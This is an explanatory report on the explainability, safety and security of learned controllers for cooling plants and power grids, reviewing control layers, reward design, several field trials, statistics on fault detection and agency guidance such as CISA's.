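# Explainability and security of learned controllers in cooling and power systems

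## How a learned controller runs a cooling plant or a power grid

A learned controller is a program that chooses settings for physical equipment using a rule learned from recorded data or by trial and error. In older controllers, an engineer wrote that rule by hand. Companies have run learned controllers on the chillers that cool large buildings and data centres, and researchers are testing them on simulated power grids. For many of these controllers, the people responsible for the plant cannot tell from the parameters why the controller took an action. That makes a fault harder to diagnose, and perhaps harder to distinguish from an attack. Some researchers try to explain a controller after training, or train it in a readable form from the start. Others would replace it with separate models that experts build and check one at a time. Readability, safety and security are different properties,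 and evidence of one may be weak evidence of the others.

### The layers of control

Large buildings and data centres use water to remove heat. Chilled water picks up heat indoors, a chiller (a large refrigeration machine) moves that heat into a second water loop, and a cooling tower outside releases it to the air. AI data centres add a stage in which coolant distribution units in the server racks supply liquid to cool the chips (*From Grid to Chip*, 2026).

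The lowest level of the control system consists of sensors and actuators (valves, pumps and fans). Above them, low-level controllers each hold one quantity at a target value, called the setpoint. Each controller moves its valve or fan in proportion to the error, which is the difference between the measurement and the setpoint, plus an integral term that builds up for as long as the error lasts. Adding a derivative term, based on how fast the error is changing, gives PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) reports that building engineers normally leave out the derivative term because heating and cooling plants respond too slowly for it to help.

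Supervisory control is the layer that picks the setpoints. In most chiller plants, this layer is a rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations, which switches machines on and off and gives each chiller a water temperature to hold. Facility managers oversee the plant through a building management system.

A power grid has similar layers, but they act faster. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a generator suddenly drops out. The spinning mass of the remaining generators immediately supplies the missing energy, which slows them down and lowers the grid's frequency. Over the next few seconds, their governors, which regulate the flow of energy to the turbines, stop the fall and hold the frequency somewhat below its target. Automatic generation control then adjusts the generators' power setpoints over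 tens of seconds to minutes, until the frequency and the exchanges with neighbouring areas are back on schedule. Economic dispatch acts more slowly and divides the load among the generators at the lowest cost. In each area, a balancing authority, such as a utility or an independent system operator, is responsible for the result. Its operators can also change the grid's topology by reconnecting lines inside substations so that power takes other routes.

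Learned controllers usually work at the supervisory layer. In the best-documented cooling trial, run with the equipment maker Trane and reported in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), the controller recommended setpoints and on/off commands. The building management system checked these and could alter them before they reached the equipment, and the low-level loops were unchanged. When no safe action remained, control returned to the Sequence of Operations, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Boitel and Zhang, 2026) argues for putting a thermostat controller at this layer too, because a setpoint is easy to confine to a safe range and PID loops already handle the low-level control. The paper adds that this preserves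 interpretability, which is true only in the limited sense that anyone can understand a setpoint of 21°C, since how the neural network arrived at it remains opaque.

Learned controllers choose setpoints by convention, but some designs let them control equipment more directly. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues identify four ways to add learning to a building's controls, from retuning a PID loop to replacing it. In *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling, learned agents that could not move the valves kept temperatures in range less well than the standard rules did, so the search for better performance may lead designers to give agents more direct control. Operators are wary of letting AI choose even setpoints. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, by Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), 31% of the 613 data-centre operators who answered the relevant question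 would let AI choose settings such as cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, and 16% would let it make configuration changes to the equipment. Most work on power grids concerns topology control and dispatch in simulators, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes real deployment as limited.

### State, action, reward and policy

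Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by rewarding the results of its actions. The state is the controller's input, the action is what it sets, the reward is a number that scores the result, and the policy is the function that maps each state to an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

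In the Trane trial, the state was 50 sensor values, recorded every five minutes. The action had 12 parts, and the reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over the five minutes. Luo and colleagues dropped the discount factor γ and totaled energy use over a fixed future period, partly because facility managers found that easier to understand.

A controller rewarded only for saving energy would do best by switching everything off, so its designers must also account for comfort and equipment limits. They can add these limits to the reward as penalties, with weights that set how many kilowatt-hours a degree of discomfort is worth. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get such weights from the people who run buildings. They instead wrote the limits as separate constraints, 59 on the actions and 24 on later sensor readings. The controller could guarantee that it met the action constraints,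 but it could meet the sensor constraints only as far as its predictions were right.

### Why these plants are hard to control

Control actions take effect after delays that vary widely. In *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), a simulated fan controller needed up to seven minutes after a jump in server load to bring the supply water back to within 0.1°C of its setpoint. In the Trane plants, a change in water flow took effect within about five minutes. Staff could change the chillers' starting order only every few weeks, so Luo and colleagues did not let the controller set it.

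Sensors measure overlapping quantities, and their readings drift. When only one chiller is running, the thermometer at its outlet and the one in the shared pipe should agree. In the Trane data, their readings slowly diverged, then jumped when someone recalibrated the thermometers. Inputs that move together also make it hard to learn cause and effect. Old operating records make this worse because the fixed rules chose many of the same actions throughout. Models that Luo and colleagues trained on such records could predict energy use well while giving almost no weight to the action, which would make them useless for choosing what to do next.

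Emergencies are rare, so training data contain few of them. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) describes an Illinois data centre where staff and contractors did not follow the procedure for draining the cooling towers before a freeze. The cooling system overloaded, and markets run by the exchange operator CME stopped for more than ten hours. CyrusOne's account does not mention a learned controller, but one trained on less than a year of a single building's history, as in the Trane trial, may have no comparable emergency in its training data.

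A transmission line has a hard thermal limit, and a lasting overload may disconnect it and push its power onto other lines. Grid operators therefore follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single component. They call this "security", which is separate from cybersecurity. Standard RL maximises average reward, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* points out that this does not guarantee the controller will avoid a catastrophic action in a rare disturbance. Dall'Anese and colleagues warn that data centres can draw power in rapid, uncertain swings that may destabilise the network.

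### Four controllers for one invented plant

The invented cooling plant below makes it easier to compare controllers. It leaves out the delays, drift and nearly all the sensors of a real plant. Its controller sets chiller output, as a percentage of the maximum, based on server load and outdoor temperature.

| | 20°C outdoors | 30°C outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| **50% server load** | 40% output | 50% output |
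| **80% server load** | 58% output | 76% output |

Compared with the mildest case, the higher load alone adds 18 percentage points to the output and the higher temperature alone adds 10. Together they add 36, which is 8 more than the sum of their separate effects. Any explanation of the 76% output has to divide those 8 points between load and temperature, and Shapley values are one way to do it.

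Four different controllers could produce this table. The simplest is a set of rules written by an engineer, such as "at 80% load and 30°C, run at 76%." Anyone can find the rule that applied and change it. But the rule does not include the reason 76% was right, and a real plant needs many such rules. Luo and colleagues describe how hard it is to write a Sequence of Operations that stays efficient in all weather and at every load as the equipment ages.

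Model predictive control (MPC) uses an explicit model of the plant, including how much heat each point of server load adds and how much cooling is lost for each degree of outdoor temperature. Every few minutes it searches for the sequence of chiller outputs that would use the least energy over the coming hours without letting the water get too warm, then applies the first step. An engineer can read the equations, limits and objective, and can check the predicted temperatures behind any choice. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that MPC can guarantee its constraints only with respect to its model. If scale builds up in a heat exchanger and nobody updates the equations, the guarantee no longer covers the real plant. Someone also has to build and maintain the model for each site, and avoiding that work is a large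 part of RL's appeal. However, Boitel and Zhang note that an RL controller trained in a simulator also depends on a model, though less visibly.

A neural network trained by RL turns the two inputs into an output through layers of weighted sums. An engineer can read every weight and learn almost nothing from them, so he or she has to query the network instead. Four queries would reproduce the table, and a fifth would show what happens at 65% load and 25°C, which cannot be determined from the table. This is practical for two inputs, but the Trane trial had 50, and testing just two levels of each in every combination would take more than a million billion queries.

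The fourth kind feeds a learned forecast to an optimiser. In *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026), one model forecasts computing demand in 30-minute steps and MPC plans the cooling. The engineer cannot see why the model made a given forecast, but the forecast is a number with a unit, and anyone can compare it with the actual demand half an hour later. The optimiser is as readable as any other MPC.

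Real systems mix these types. The campus chiller controller in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) passes a learned 24-hour forecast to an RL agent, and both parts are opaque. But learned models are not always opaque. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes an older data-centre controller that learned a linear model of the building from data, so an engineer can read the model's coefficients.

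The Trane controller fits none of the four neatly. Its neural networks predict the energy use and the 24 constrained readings for about 100,000 candidate actions. Ordinary code then discards the candidates that would break a limit and chooses among the rest. An engineer can inspect the predictions for each candidate, but not the reasons behind them. Luo and colleagues call this RL and say it resembles the system that cooled Google's data centres, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the Google system as confirmed RL without a public primary source. Knowing which parts of the controller can be inspected is more useful than the label to anyone responsible for a plant.

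### Safety, security and what an auditor needs

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, covers operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment. It distinguishes safety from security, which people often confuse in ordinary speech. Safety here means functional safety, the prevention of physical harm to people or property, while security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it.

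A forged sensor reading in the toy plant is both a safety problem and a security problem. By contrast, a jammed valve threatens safety without an attacker, and a stolen sensor log breaches security without affecting the cooling. Suppose the load is 80% and it is 30°C outside, but someone forges the temperature reading so that the controller receives 20°C. It sets the chiller to 58% when the plant needs 76%, and the servers begin to warm. An engineer's written rule with the same four values would make the same mistake. Being able to read the rule would help engineers work out what went wrong, but it would not have stopped the attack.

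CISA distinguishes explainability, which concerns the reasoning behind an individual decision, from transparency, which concerns how open the development and operation of the whole system are. A company could publish its training data, code and weights and still be unable to say why the chiller went to 76% on Tuesday afternoon, or it could explain that decision and keep everything else secret. CISA encourages operators to look for interpretable models and explanation tools, but leaves open whether such tools are good enough for OT.

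After an incident, an auditor has to reconstruct what the controller sensed, what it did and why. CISA's example of an audit trail, for a maintenance system, is a log of timestamps, inputs and outputs. CISA also asks more generally that logs distinguish the AI from human users and other machines. These records cover most of what the controller sensed and did, but a logged thermometer reading may differ from the actual water temperature. If the building management system can alter a command, as it could in the Trane trial, the log needs both the command the controller sent and the one the equipment received.

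The reason for an action is harder to recover. Luo and colleagues retrained their models every day, so an auditor would need the version that was running at the time. To collect more varied data, their controller also sometimes drew an action at random from those it predicted to be acceptable, favouring actions with low predicted energy use or uncertain predictions. A setpoint may therefore be partly the result of a random draw, which an auditor can identify only if the draw was logged. With the inputs, model version and draw on file, an auditor can rerun the calculation and get the same action. Rerunning a written rule also shows which line produced the action, but rerunning a neural network only gives 76% again, so the auditor needs another way to find out why.

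## What field trials of learned cooling controllers show

Several organisations have let learned controllers run working cooling and heating plants. Their reports describe the energy savings in some detail, but give less detail about what staff could see of the reasons for a controller's actions, or how anyone noticed when it went wrong.

### Google's data centres

As Miller reported in *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency* (2014), Google began with a neural network that analysed data from its server farms and recommended improvements, while people stayed in charge. Google (2016) later described a test on a live data centre. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that recommendations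 would not break operating limits.

Google reported that machine-learning control cut cooling energy by 40%, which reduced PUE overhead (the part of PUE above 1) by 15%. At a site with a PUE of 1.10, that reduction would lower PUE to 1.085. A graph in the same account (DeepMind, 2016) shows PUE dropping when machine-learning control is turned on and jumping back when it is turned off. The weather is unlikely to explain such a sharp change, but the graph covers only one typical day of testing.

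Operators found that the system's recommendations took too much effort to carry out, and asked whether it could act on its own. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the autonomous system that followed. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. Software chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met the safety limits, and the local control system checked it again before acting. The energy needed per ton of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below nine months later. Their graph plots a trailing twelve-month figure, which should even out the seasons, but a comparison with the past can't separate the controller's effect from other changes at the sites.

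These accounts show that Google's system predicted the results of candidate actions and then searched among them. Google trained the 2016 networks on past readings from thousands of sensors, and the 2018 system ruled out low-confidence actions. Gamble and Gao do not use the term "reinforcement learning", which appears in press coverage such as *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). That report and the system's resemblance to the Trane controller are weak evidence for the label. The label fits a different Google system better. In *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) call their work reinforcement learning and describe a controller that learned to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor after a few hours of exploration.

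Operators of the 2018 system could see the algorithm's confidence in a proposed change and could switch back to the old rules at any time. The confidence level was useful for deciding whether to intervene, but it didn't explain why the change was proposed. According to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018), during a tornado watch in the American Midwest the system changed a cooling plant's settings in a way its operators found counterintuitive. On closer inspection, they concluded that the change saved energy in those conditions. They had to work this out from their own knowledge of the plant, and until they did, they might not have been able to tell whether the change was sensible or dangerous.

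Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including an automatic move to a neutral state if the controller breaks a limit. They do not say how often any of these mechanisms were triggered.

### Two buildings with Trane

Luo and colleagues tested their controller on a chiller plant that cools several university buildings, and on a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each test lasted three months, in the season between warm and cool weather. The learned controller and the existing Sequence of Operations ran on alternate days, so that both would operate under similar weather and weekly patterns of use.

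The analysis left out the first two hours after each change of controller. It grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers only within the same group, and weighted each difference by the time the plant spent in that group. This design is much stronger than a comparison with last year's bills.

The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the baseline at one site and 13% less at the other. The baseline, the Sequence of Operations, was fairly demanding because engineers had tuned it while preparing the buildings for the trial. Savings were largest in cool weather with a low load. On hot days with a high load, the machines run close to full capacity, so the controller has few options. There is also the least spare cooling at these times to make up for a bad decision.

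The learned controller stayed within its sensor limits about as often as the Sequence of Operations did. Both sometimes went outside them, partly because some of the limits were too tight.

The Sequence of Operations ran each plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the learned controller's recommendations. Control returned to the Sequence of Operations automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or could find no action that met every limit. The developers and Trane could also return control manually. When no action met every limit, the engineers sometimes found that the limits conflicted with each other rather than that the plant was in danger, and they corrected those limits with Trane.

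Before deploying a model, Luo and colleagues tested it against a few dozen relationships that experts expected and past data supported, for example that two chillers use more energy than one when the load is low. To test this one, they took a recorded moment, changed only the number of chillers, and checked whether the predicted energy use moved in the right direction by about the right amount. The predictions of early models did not change at all. The average score on these tests became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model, even when a better score came with a larger ordinary prediction error. The paper does not describe any display that explained the controller's decisions to facility managers.

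Handwritten rules, rather than the network, determined how many chillers to run, because a chiller could switch on or off only once every two hours and the model's horizon was just 15 minutes.

Many of the faults came from sensors. Readings went missing, stuck at one value, jumped suddenly or used different units from the limits. Automatic checks caught many of these problems, but the team found others only by watching the controller closely or after the plant had taken control back from it. The engineers regularly compared the controller's decisions with those of the Sequence of Operations, the plant's old rules. Several times, they found that a limit was stopping the learned controller from doing something the old rules did routinely.

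The controller correctly set a chiller to 47°F even though the water in the shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). The chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the shared pipe, so a setpoint of 47°F produced water that the shared thermometer measured at 45°F. An operator who saw only the setpoint would have had good reason to suspect a fault. The learned correction would become a fault if a technician recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, because a setpoint of 47°F would then deliver water 2°F too warm until the model adjusted.

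### Server rooms at Meta and in China

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021 at one data-centre region, where a controller trained in a physics simulator directly sets the airflow. The simulator starts from recorded conditions and tries out actions, and the policy trains on those that score best. Over a couple of years, Meta measured average savings of 20% in fan energy and 4% in water, and it reports that temperatures never went out of specification.

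Meta's building management system previously calculated the airflow from a few inputs, such as computing load and the pressure difference between the cold and hot aisles (the spaces in front of and behind the servers). An engineer could have checked that calculation by hand. Meta does not describe what its staff can see of how the new controller makes decisions, or any fault they had to diagnose. In 2024 Meta was extending the controller to its other existing data centres.

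In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller without a simulator. They used offline RL, which learns only from records of past operation, with 20 months of records from one server room and 15 months from another. Both rooms are in a commercial data centre in China and host a large video-sharing website. Unlike the Trane controller, this controller directly sets the fan speed and water-valve opening of each air-cooling unit.

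The method starts with a reward for each five-minute step:

r = r₀ − β₁Σf³ − β₂Σln(1 + e^(T − T\*)) − β₃Σv − β₄Σln(1 + e^(L − L\*))

Here f is a unit's fan speed, v is its valve opening, T is a cold-aisle temperature, L is the temperature of the air leaving a unit, and T\* and L\* are their limits. The constant r₀ only keeps the reward positive, and the β weights give the other terms a similar size. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so slowing a fan by 10% cuts its power by about 27%. The logarithms are close to zero while the air is well below its limit and rise steadily once the air is above it. The reward therefore penalizes overheating but does not rule it out. In tests on a small rig, Zhan and colleagues raised the cold-aisle penalty to five and ten times its normal weight. Temperatures stayed within the limit and energy use changed little, so the result does not seem to depend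 on a finely tuned weight.

A neural network then learns how the room responds. Its structure links each sensor to its neighbours and to the cooling units near it, which builds in some of what engineers know about the room. The network compresses the readings and actions into shorter lists of numbers, zₛ and zₐ. One function, f(zₛ, zₐ), predicts how zₛ will change over the next step, and another, g, predicts the change when the same step runs backwards. The two predicted changes should be equal and opposite, and training penalises any deviation from this.

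This is the "physics-informed" part of the method. It is based on the idea that the basic laws of physics also hold with time reversed, although the spread of heat through a room is not reversible. In practice, it is a consistency check that discourages the model from fitting noise, but it does not guarantee anything about the temperature.

Finally, training looks for the policy π that makes the following as large as possible, on average over the records:

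λQ − (π(s) − a)² − ℓ

Q is the long-run reward that the model predicts for the policy's action, λ sets the weight of that reward, a is the recorded action, and ℓ is the mismatch between the forward and backward predictions. The squared term keeps the policy close to the old controllers' actions, for which there is evidence of the results. The last term steers it away from actions for which the two predictions disagree.

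Before connecting a policy to the equipment, the team scored it on recorded data and inspected its proposed actions. The data centre's operator let it control four units per room at first, then six, then all ten or eleven. Each command was the average of the policy's last five outputs, to prevent sudden jumps. The commands therefore took 20 minutes to fully reflect the policy's response to a sudden change, and an auditor would need all five outputs to reproduce one command.

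The experiments ran for more than 2,000 hours between January and December 2024. Zhan and colleagues reported no thermal safety violations. The cooling units used 14–21% less energy per unit of server energy than under the default PID controllers. This figure excludes the chillers that supply the cold water. In one room, the saving was about 5 kW, while the servers drew about 550 kW. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly, which could have shifted some of the work to the chillers, but the pump speed and the temperature of the incoming water stayed steady.

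The largest savings come from an uneven comparison between seasons. The PID figures date from two days in early May, while the runs with every unit under learned control took place in late October and November. Zhan and colleagues also recorded the days just before and after each room's switch to learned control. The energy ratio fell over those days too, so the season is unlikely to explain the whole saving.

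The learned controller also lacked full control for many of the 2,000 hours. In a 14-day run in June, it controlled four of one room's ten units while PID controllers ran the other six. The two full-control runs in the main comparison lasted 24 and 55 hours.

Operators could watch the policy's behaviour, but Zhan and colleagues do not describe any tool that would show them why it chose a fan speed. When one rack's load fell sharply and then rose again, the learned controller adjusted its unit, while a nearby PID controller kept its fan speed unchanged and barely moved its valve. During one PID run, the PID controllers made a burst of drastic adjustments. The clearest failures of learned control happened on the small test rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where two other RL methods saved energy but let the cold aisle get too warm. The production record does not include failures of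 this kind because Zhan and colleagues would not risk those methods on live servers.

### A heat pump in an occupied house

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) tested a controller in an occupied detached house in the Madrid area. Every half hour, the controller set the temperature of the heat pump's water and opened or closed the valve for each heating circuit. The team trained it on a simulation of the house and then installed it without further training.

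The trial ran from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Temperatures mostly stayed within the comfort range, apart from brief peaks of less than 1°C above it in a bathroom and dressing area. Manjavacas and colleagues did not run a conventional controller in the house for comparison, so the trial did not measure any saving. They wanted to find out whether the whole arrangement would work, and they are unusually open about the problems they met.

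Wi-Fi relays operated the valves, and the metal boxes that normally house such equipment can block the signal. When a relay lost its connection, a valve could stay in the wrong position until the next decision half an hour later. Two readings the controller had used in training were not available in the house, so the team had to retrain it without them. Indoor humidity also differed from the simulation because people took showers and left the bathroom door open, and the team had to extend the building model to account for this.

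Some rooms kept getting warmer when they should not have. The team checked the valve records, found the valves closed, and concluded that sunshine was heating the rooms. They needed a log of actions and temperatures to work this out, but did not need an explanation of the controller's reasoning.

The researchers also analysed the controller's reasoning using SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, but only in the simulated house. Indoor temperature, humidity, and the time and date had the most influence on its choices. Humidity was also one of the inputs that differed most between the real house and the simulation, so this kind of analysis could help an installer decide which sensors to check first. The date raises a similar concern, because the month was one of the controller's inputs and the trial ran into April, while the simulated heating seasons ended in March.

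### What a fault-free trial can show

Average savings are easy to measure because every hour of a trial adds evidence about them, but a trial can end before a rare fault appears. Suppose a controller has a dangerous fault that appears on average once in 20,000 hours, or about once every 2.3 years of continuous running. If the risk is the same in every hour, the probability of seeing no fault in t hours is e^(−t/20,000). A 2,000-hour trial would therefore miss the fault with probability e^(−0.1), or about 90%.

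So a clean trial is only weak evidence against such a fault. Someone who initially thought the controller was equally likely to have this fault or no fault would end up about 52.5% confident that it had none.

By the same formula, a trial of t hours has at least a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs more often than once every t/3 hours. If the trial reveals no fault, any remaining fault is probably less frequent than that.

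| Fault-free running time | Chance of missing a once-in-20,000-hour fault | Faults it can rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 310 hours (the Madrid house) | 98% | More than one in about 100 hours |
| 1,100 hours (the most one Trane site could provide) | 95% | More than one in about 370 hours |
| 2,000 hours (the Chinese data centre) | 90% | More than one in about 670 hours |
| 60,000 hours | 5% | More than one in about 20,000 hours |

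Sixty thousand hours is nearly seven years at one site. Thirty similar sites could accumulate those hours in under three months, but a company that installs a controller at many sites will also see its rare faults more often. Across 100 sites, a fault that occurs once every 20,000 hours would appear about every eight days.

Even these figures overstate the evidence from the trials, because they assume that the controller and its surroundings stay the same. The controller in the Trane trial was retrained daily, so hours from July are only partial evidence about the version that ran in October. Hours in mild weather provide little evidence about how a controller would perform in a heatwave, and hours when PID controllers ran most of the room provide little evidence about how a learned controller would run all of it.

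Handbacks, in which a safeguard removes the learned controller, could provide more evidence of how often it runs into problems, well before any equipment overheats. Google probably has the most useful record of them, since its system ran in several data centres, but Gamble and Gao published the savings without a count of handbacks. Luo and colleagues mention cases in which the plant rejected their controller and explain some of the causes, but they don't give a count either. With handback counts for both the learned controller and the old rules, a plant manager could compare the two controllers' reliability as well as their energy use.

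Published trials may also overrepresent successes. The developers wrote most of these reports, often with a commercial partner, and a company whose controller failed would have little reason to publish. Manjavacas and colleagues describe real deployments in buildings as extremely limited, so including even a few unpublished failures could make the overall results look considerably worse.

None of the trial reports describes a test in which someone deliberately falsified a reading or a command. The closest examples are accidental faults, such as the Trane thermometer that read 2°F too high or the relays that dropped off the Wi-Fi in Madrid. The Trane controller coped with a steady error that was present in its training data, but an attacker could introduce a larger error suddenly, on the hottest afternoon of the year. The formula above does not cover this case because it applies to faults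 that arrive at random.

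## What grid operators and security agencies report about opaque controllers

The companies that ran the cooling trials wrote mainly about energy, while utilities, grid operators and security agencies have written more about what could go wrong. Most of what they offer is professional judgement. CISA's guidance on AI in operational technology lists ten risks and their likely effects, but gives no figures for how often any of them has caused an incident. The list helps a plant manager decide what to prepare for, but is much less useful for deciding which risk to spend the most money on.

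### How far AI acts on grids today

Regulators have only recently begun to ask utilities how much AI they use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission launched the first stage of an inquiry into AI use by gas, water and electric utilities. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls it an audit. According to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, the commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and the policies that govern them, and noted that the extent of AI use in the state "remains unclear". The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) reports that the first filings are due within 60 days, by mid-November, and that utilities must report twice a year.

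Utilities must also state whether each model is generative AI or classical machine learning, but the inventory would be more useful if it also recorded whether each system can act without a person's approval. The commission's definition of an AI system covers anything machine-based that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that forecasts outages and one that opens breakers would both qualify, and both could be listed as classical machine learning.

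The AI uses that utilities have made public are mostly forecasting, inspection and advice. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. ERCOT runs the grid for about 90% of Texas's load, and its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses, neither of which controls equipment.

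| Organisation | What the AI does | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Con Edison, New York City | Looks for equipment problems before they affect customers | Inspection |
| New York Power Authority | Analyses drone data to manage vegetation | Inspection |
| National Grid | Helps free up capacity to connect large customers | Planning |
| ERCOT | Forecasts battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers | Forecast |
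| ERCOT | Flags unusual market prices | Monitoring |
| Santee Cooper, South Carolina | Forecasts weather and demand | Forecast |

In its white paper, ERCOT proposes software that would give operators recommendations during critical moments. It expects AI-driven automation to reduce manual errors and improve real-time control, and it describes reinforcement learning as a way to balance supply and demand. These are plans, and current practice as described in the paper is much more modest.

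Other bodies have also studied the move of machine learning from forecasting into operations. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, published a white paper on machine learning in real-time operations. The American Public Power Association's summary links the paper to the growing complexity of the bulk power system. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, ran a working group from 2022 to 2024 on how machine learning affects network operators. The group presented AI partly as a remedy for data overload and operators' mental load.

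A wrong forecast can harm a utility even if the forecasting model controls no equipment. Santee Cooper's chief financial officer told journalists that a one-degree difference in the weather forecast can change demand by about 100 MW, and that emergency power on a freezing or very hot day could cost up to $100,000 an hour. The utility previously used traditional meteorological models and is now adopting Google's learned weather model. Staff may not be able to explain why the new model predicts a cold morning, but they can check the prediction the next day. The utility says people will remain responsible for accountability and risk management. It also plans to let AI agents carry out some multi-step processes autonomously, but declined to tell Utility Dive which ones.

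AI comes closest to acting on the grid at the customer's end. When a utility asks a data centre to use less power, software from Emerald AI works out how, for example by slowing computing jobs, moving them elsewhere or adjusting the cooling. In a UK test, the software cut an AI load by more than a third in under a minute. Emerald AI's head of product says it does not directly control the data centre's operations and keeps within limits that both sides agree in advance.

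If a data centre's owner wants a faster connection and more capacity, Silicon Valley Power, a utility preparing to test the arrangement, still wants full control of the breaker that can disconnect the site. The breaker is an attractive safeguard because it works whether or not anyone understands the software. However, Anuja Ratnayake of the Electric Power Research Institute warned that a sudden cut could put the data centre's hardware at risk, and that the instant loss of a gigawatt-scale data centre would cause other problems on the grid.

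CISA's examples of AI in industrial plants are also mostly advisory. It arranges them by the Purdue Model, which ranks a plant's systems from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. At level 1, small trained models may run on local controllers to detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state. At levels 2 and 3, the examples are early warnings of equipment faults, maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators. None of the examples is a learned controller that chooses setpoints for a whole cooling plant, although Google had one running by 2018.

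Some of the agencies' concerns apply to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, rather than to learned controllers. New York's list of risks begins with "hallucinations", and CISA writes that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". ERCOT adds that they have had little training on power systems and are not adapted to physical principles. A network that picks a water temperature from 50 sensor readings cannot invent a document or misquote a manual, but it can be badly wrong in new conditions, which is closer to what the New York commission calls "functional brittleness".

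### Slow diagnosis and long recovery

CISA says in its table that errors will be harder to diagnose and correct when people cannot understand how a model reached a decision. It lists the effects as longer recovery, lower availability, harder troubleshooting and risks to physical safety.

The invented cooling plant shows how the delay could arise. Suppose the server load is 80%, it is 30°C outside, and the chiller is running at 58% when it should be at 76%. If the controller is a table written by an engineer, 58% appears only at 80% load and 20°C. It is not 20°C outside, so the engineer checks the thermometer.

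With an opaque controller and 50 inputs, the same 58% command has many possible causes. A sensor may be wrong, last night's retraining may have changed the model, the controller may have tried an unusual action to collect data, or another system may have altered the command on its way to the chiller. The servers keep getting warmer while the engineer rules these out one at a time.

This mechanism is plausible, but CISA does not estimate how much delay it causes. Researchers could measure the delay fairly easily by planting the same faults in two simulated plants, one with a readable controller and one with an opaque one, and timing how long engineers took to find them.

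Operators can sometimes recover without diagnosing the fault. CISA advises plants to keep a way of returning to traditional automation or manual control, and switching to the old rules will fix the immediate problem if the learned controller is at fault. But if the thermometer is at fault, the old rules will use the same 20°C reading and also output 58%, so the switch will have removed a working controller without fixing the fault.

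CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. For example, an engineer who steps outside on a hot afternoon has good reason to doubt a reading of 20°C, even without knowing anything about the model. This kind of check takes little effort and works for every type of controller, but it won't help much when every sensor is right and the fault is in the model's reasoning.

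### Drift and false alarms

A model drifts when it becomes less accurate because conditions no longer resemble its training data. CISA cites changes to the production process as one cause. In a cooling plant, that could be a new chiller, a different mix of servers or scale building up in a heat exchanger.

Operators can often detect drift without understanding the model if it makes predictions. The Trane controller predicted energy use and sensor readings for each action, so anyone could compare them with the results. When a policy outputs only a fan speed, operators have no prediction to check and must watch for indirect signs, such as rising energy use, which could equally come from hot weather or busy servers.

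Readability matters more once someone notices the drift. In a model made of equations, an engineer can look for the equation that no longer fits and may find that a heat exchanger is transferring less heat than it should. An opaque model can only be retrained, and retraining could hide the fault. If the model learns that the plant now needs more water flow for the same cooling, its predictions become accurate again while scale keeps building up in the heat exchanger.

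CISA recommends setting limits on safe behaviour and using statistical checks to flag unusual outputs. Because false alarms from these checks distract operators and may cause unnecessary shutdowns, CISA also advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones. Take a hypothetical plant with four real faults a year, and a monitor that checks it every five minutes, wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of checks, and catches 95% of real faults. The monitor would raise about 1,050 false alarms a year and about four real ones.

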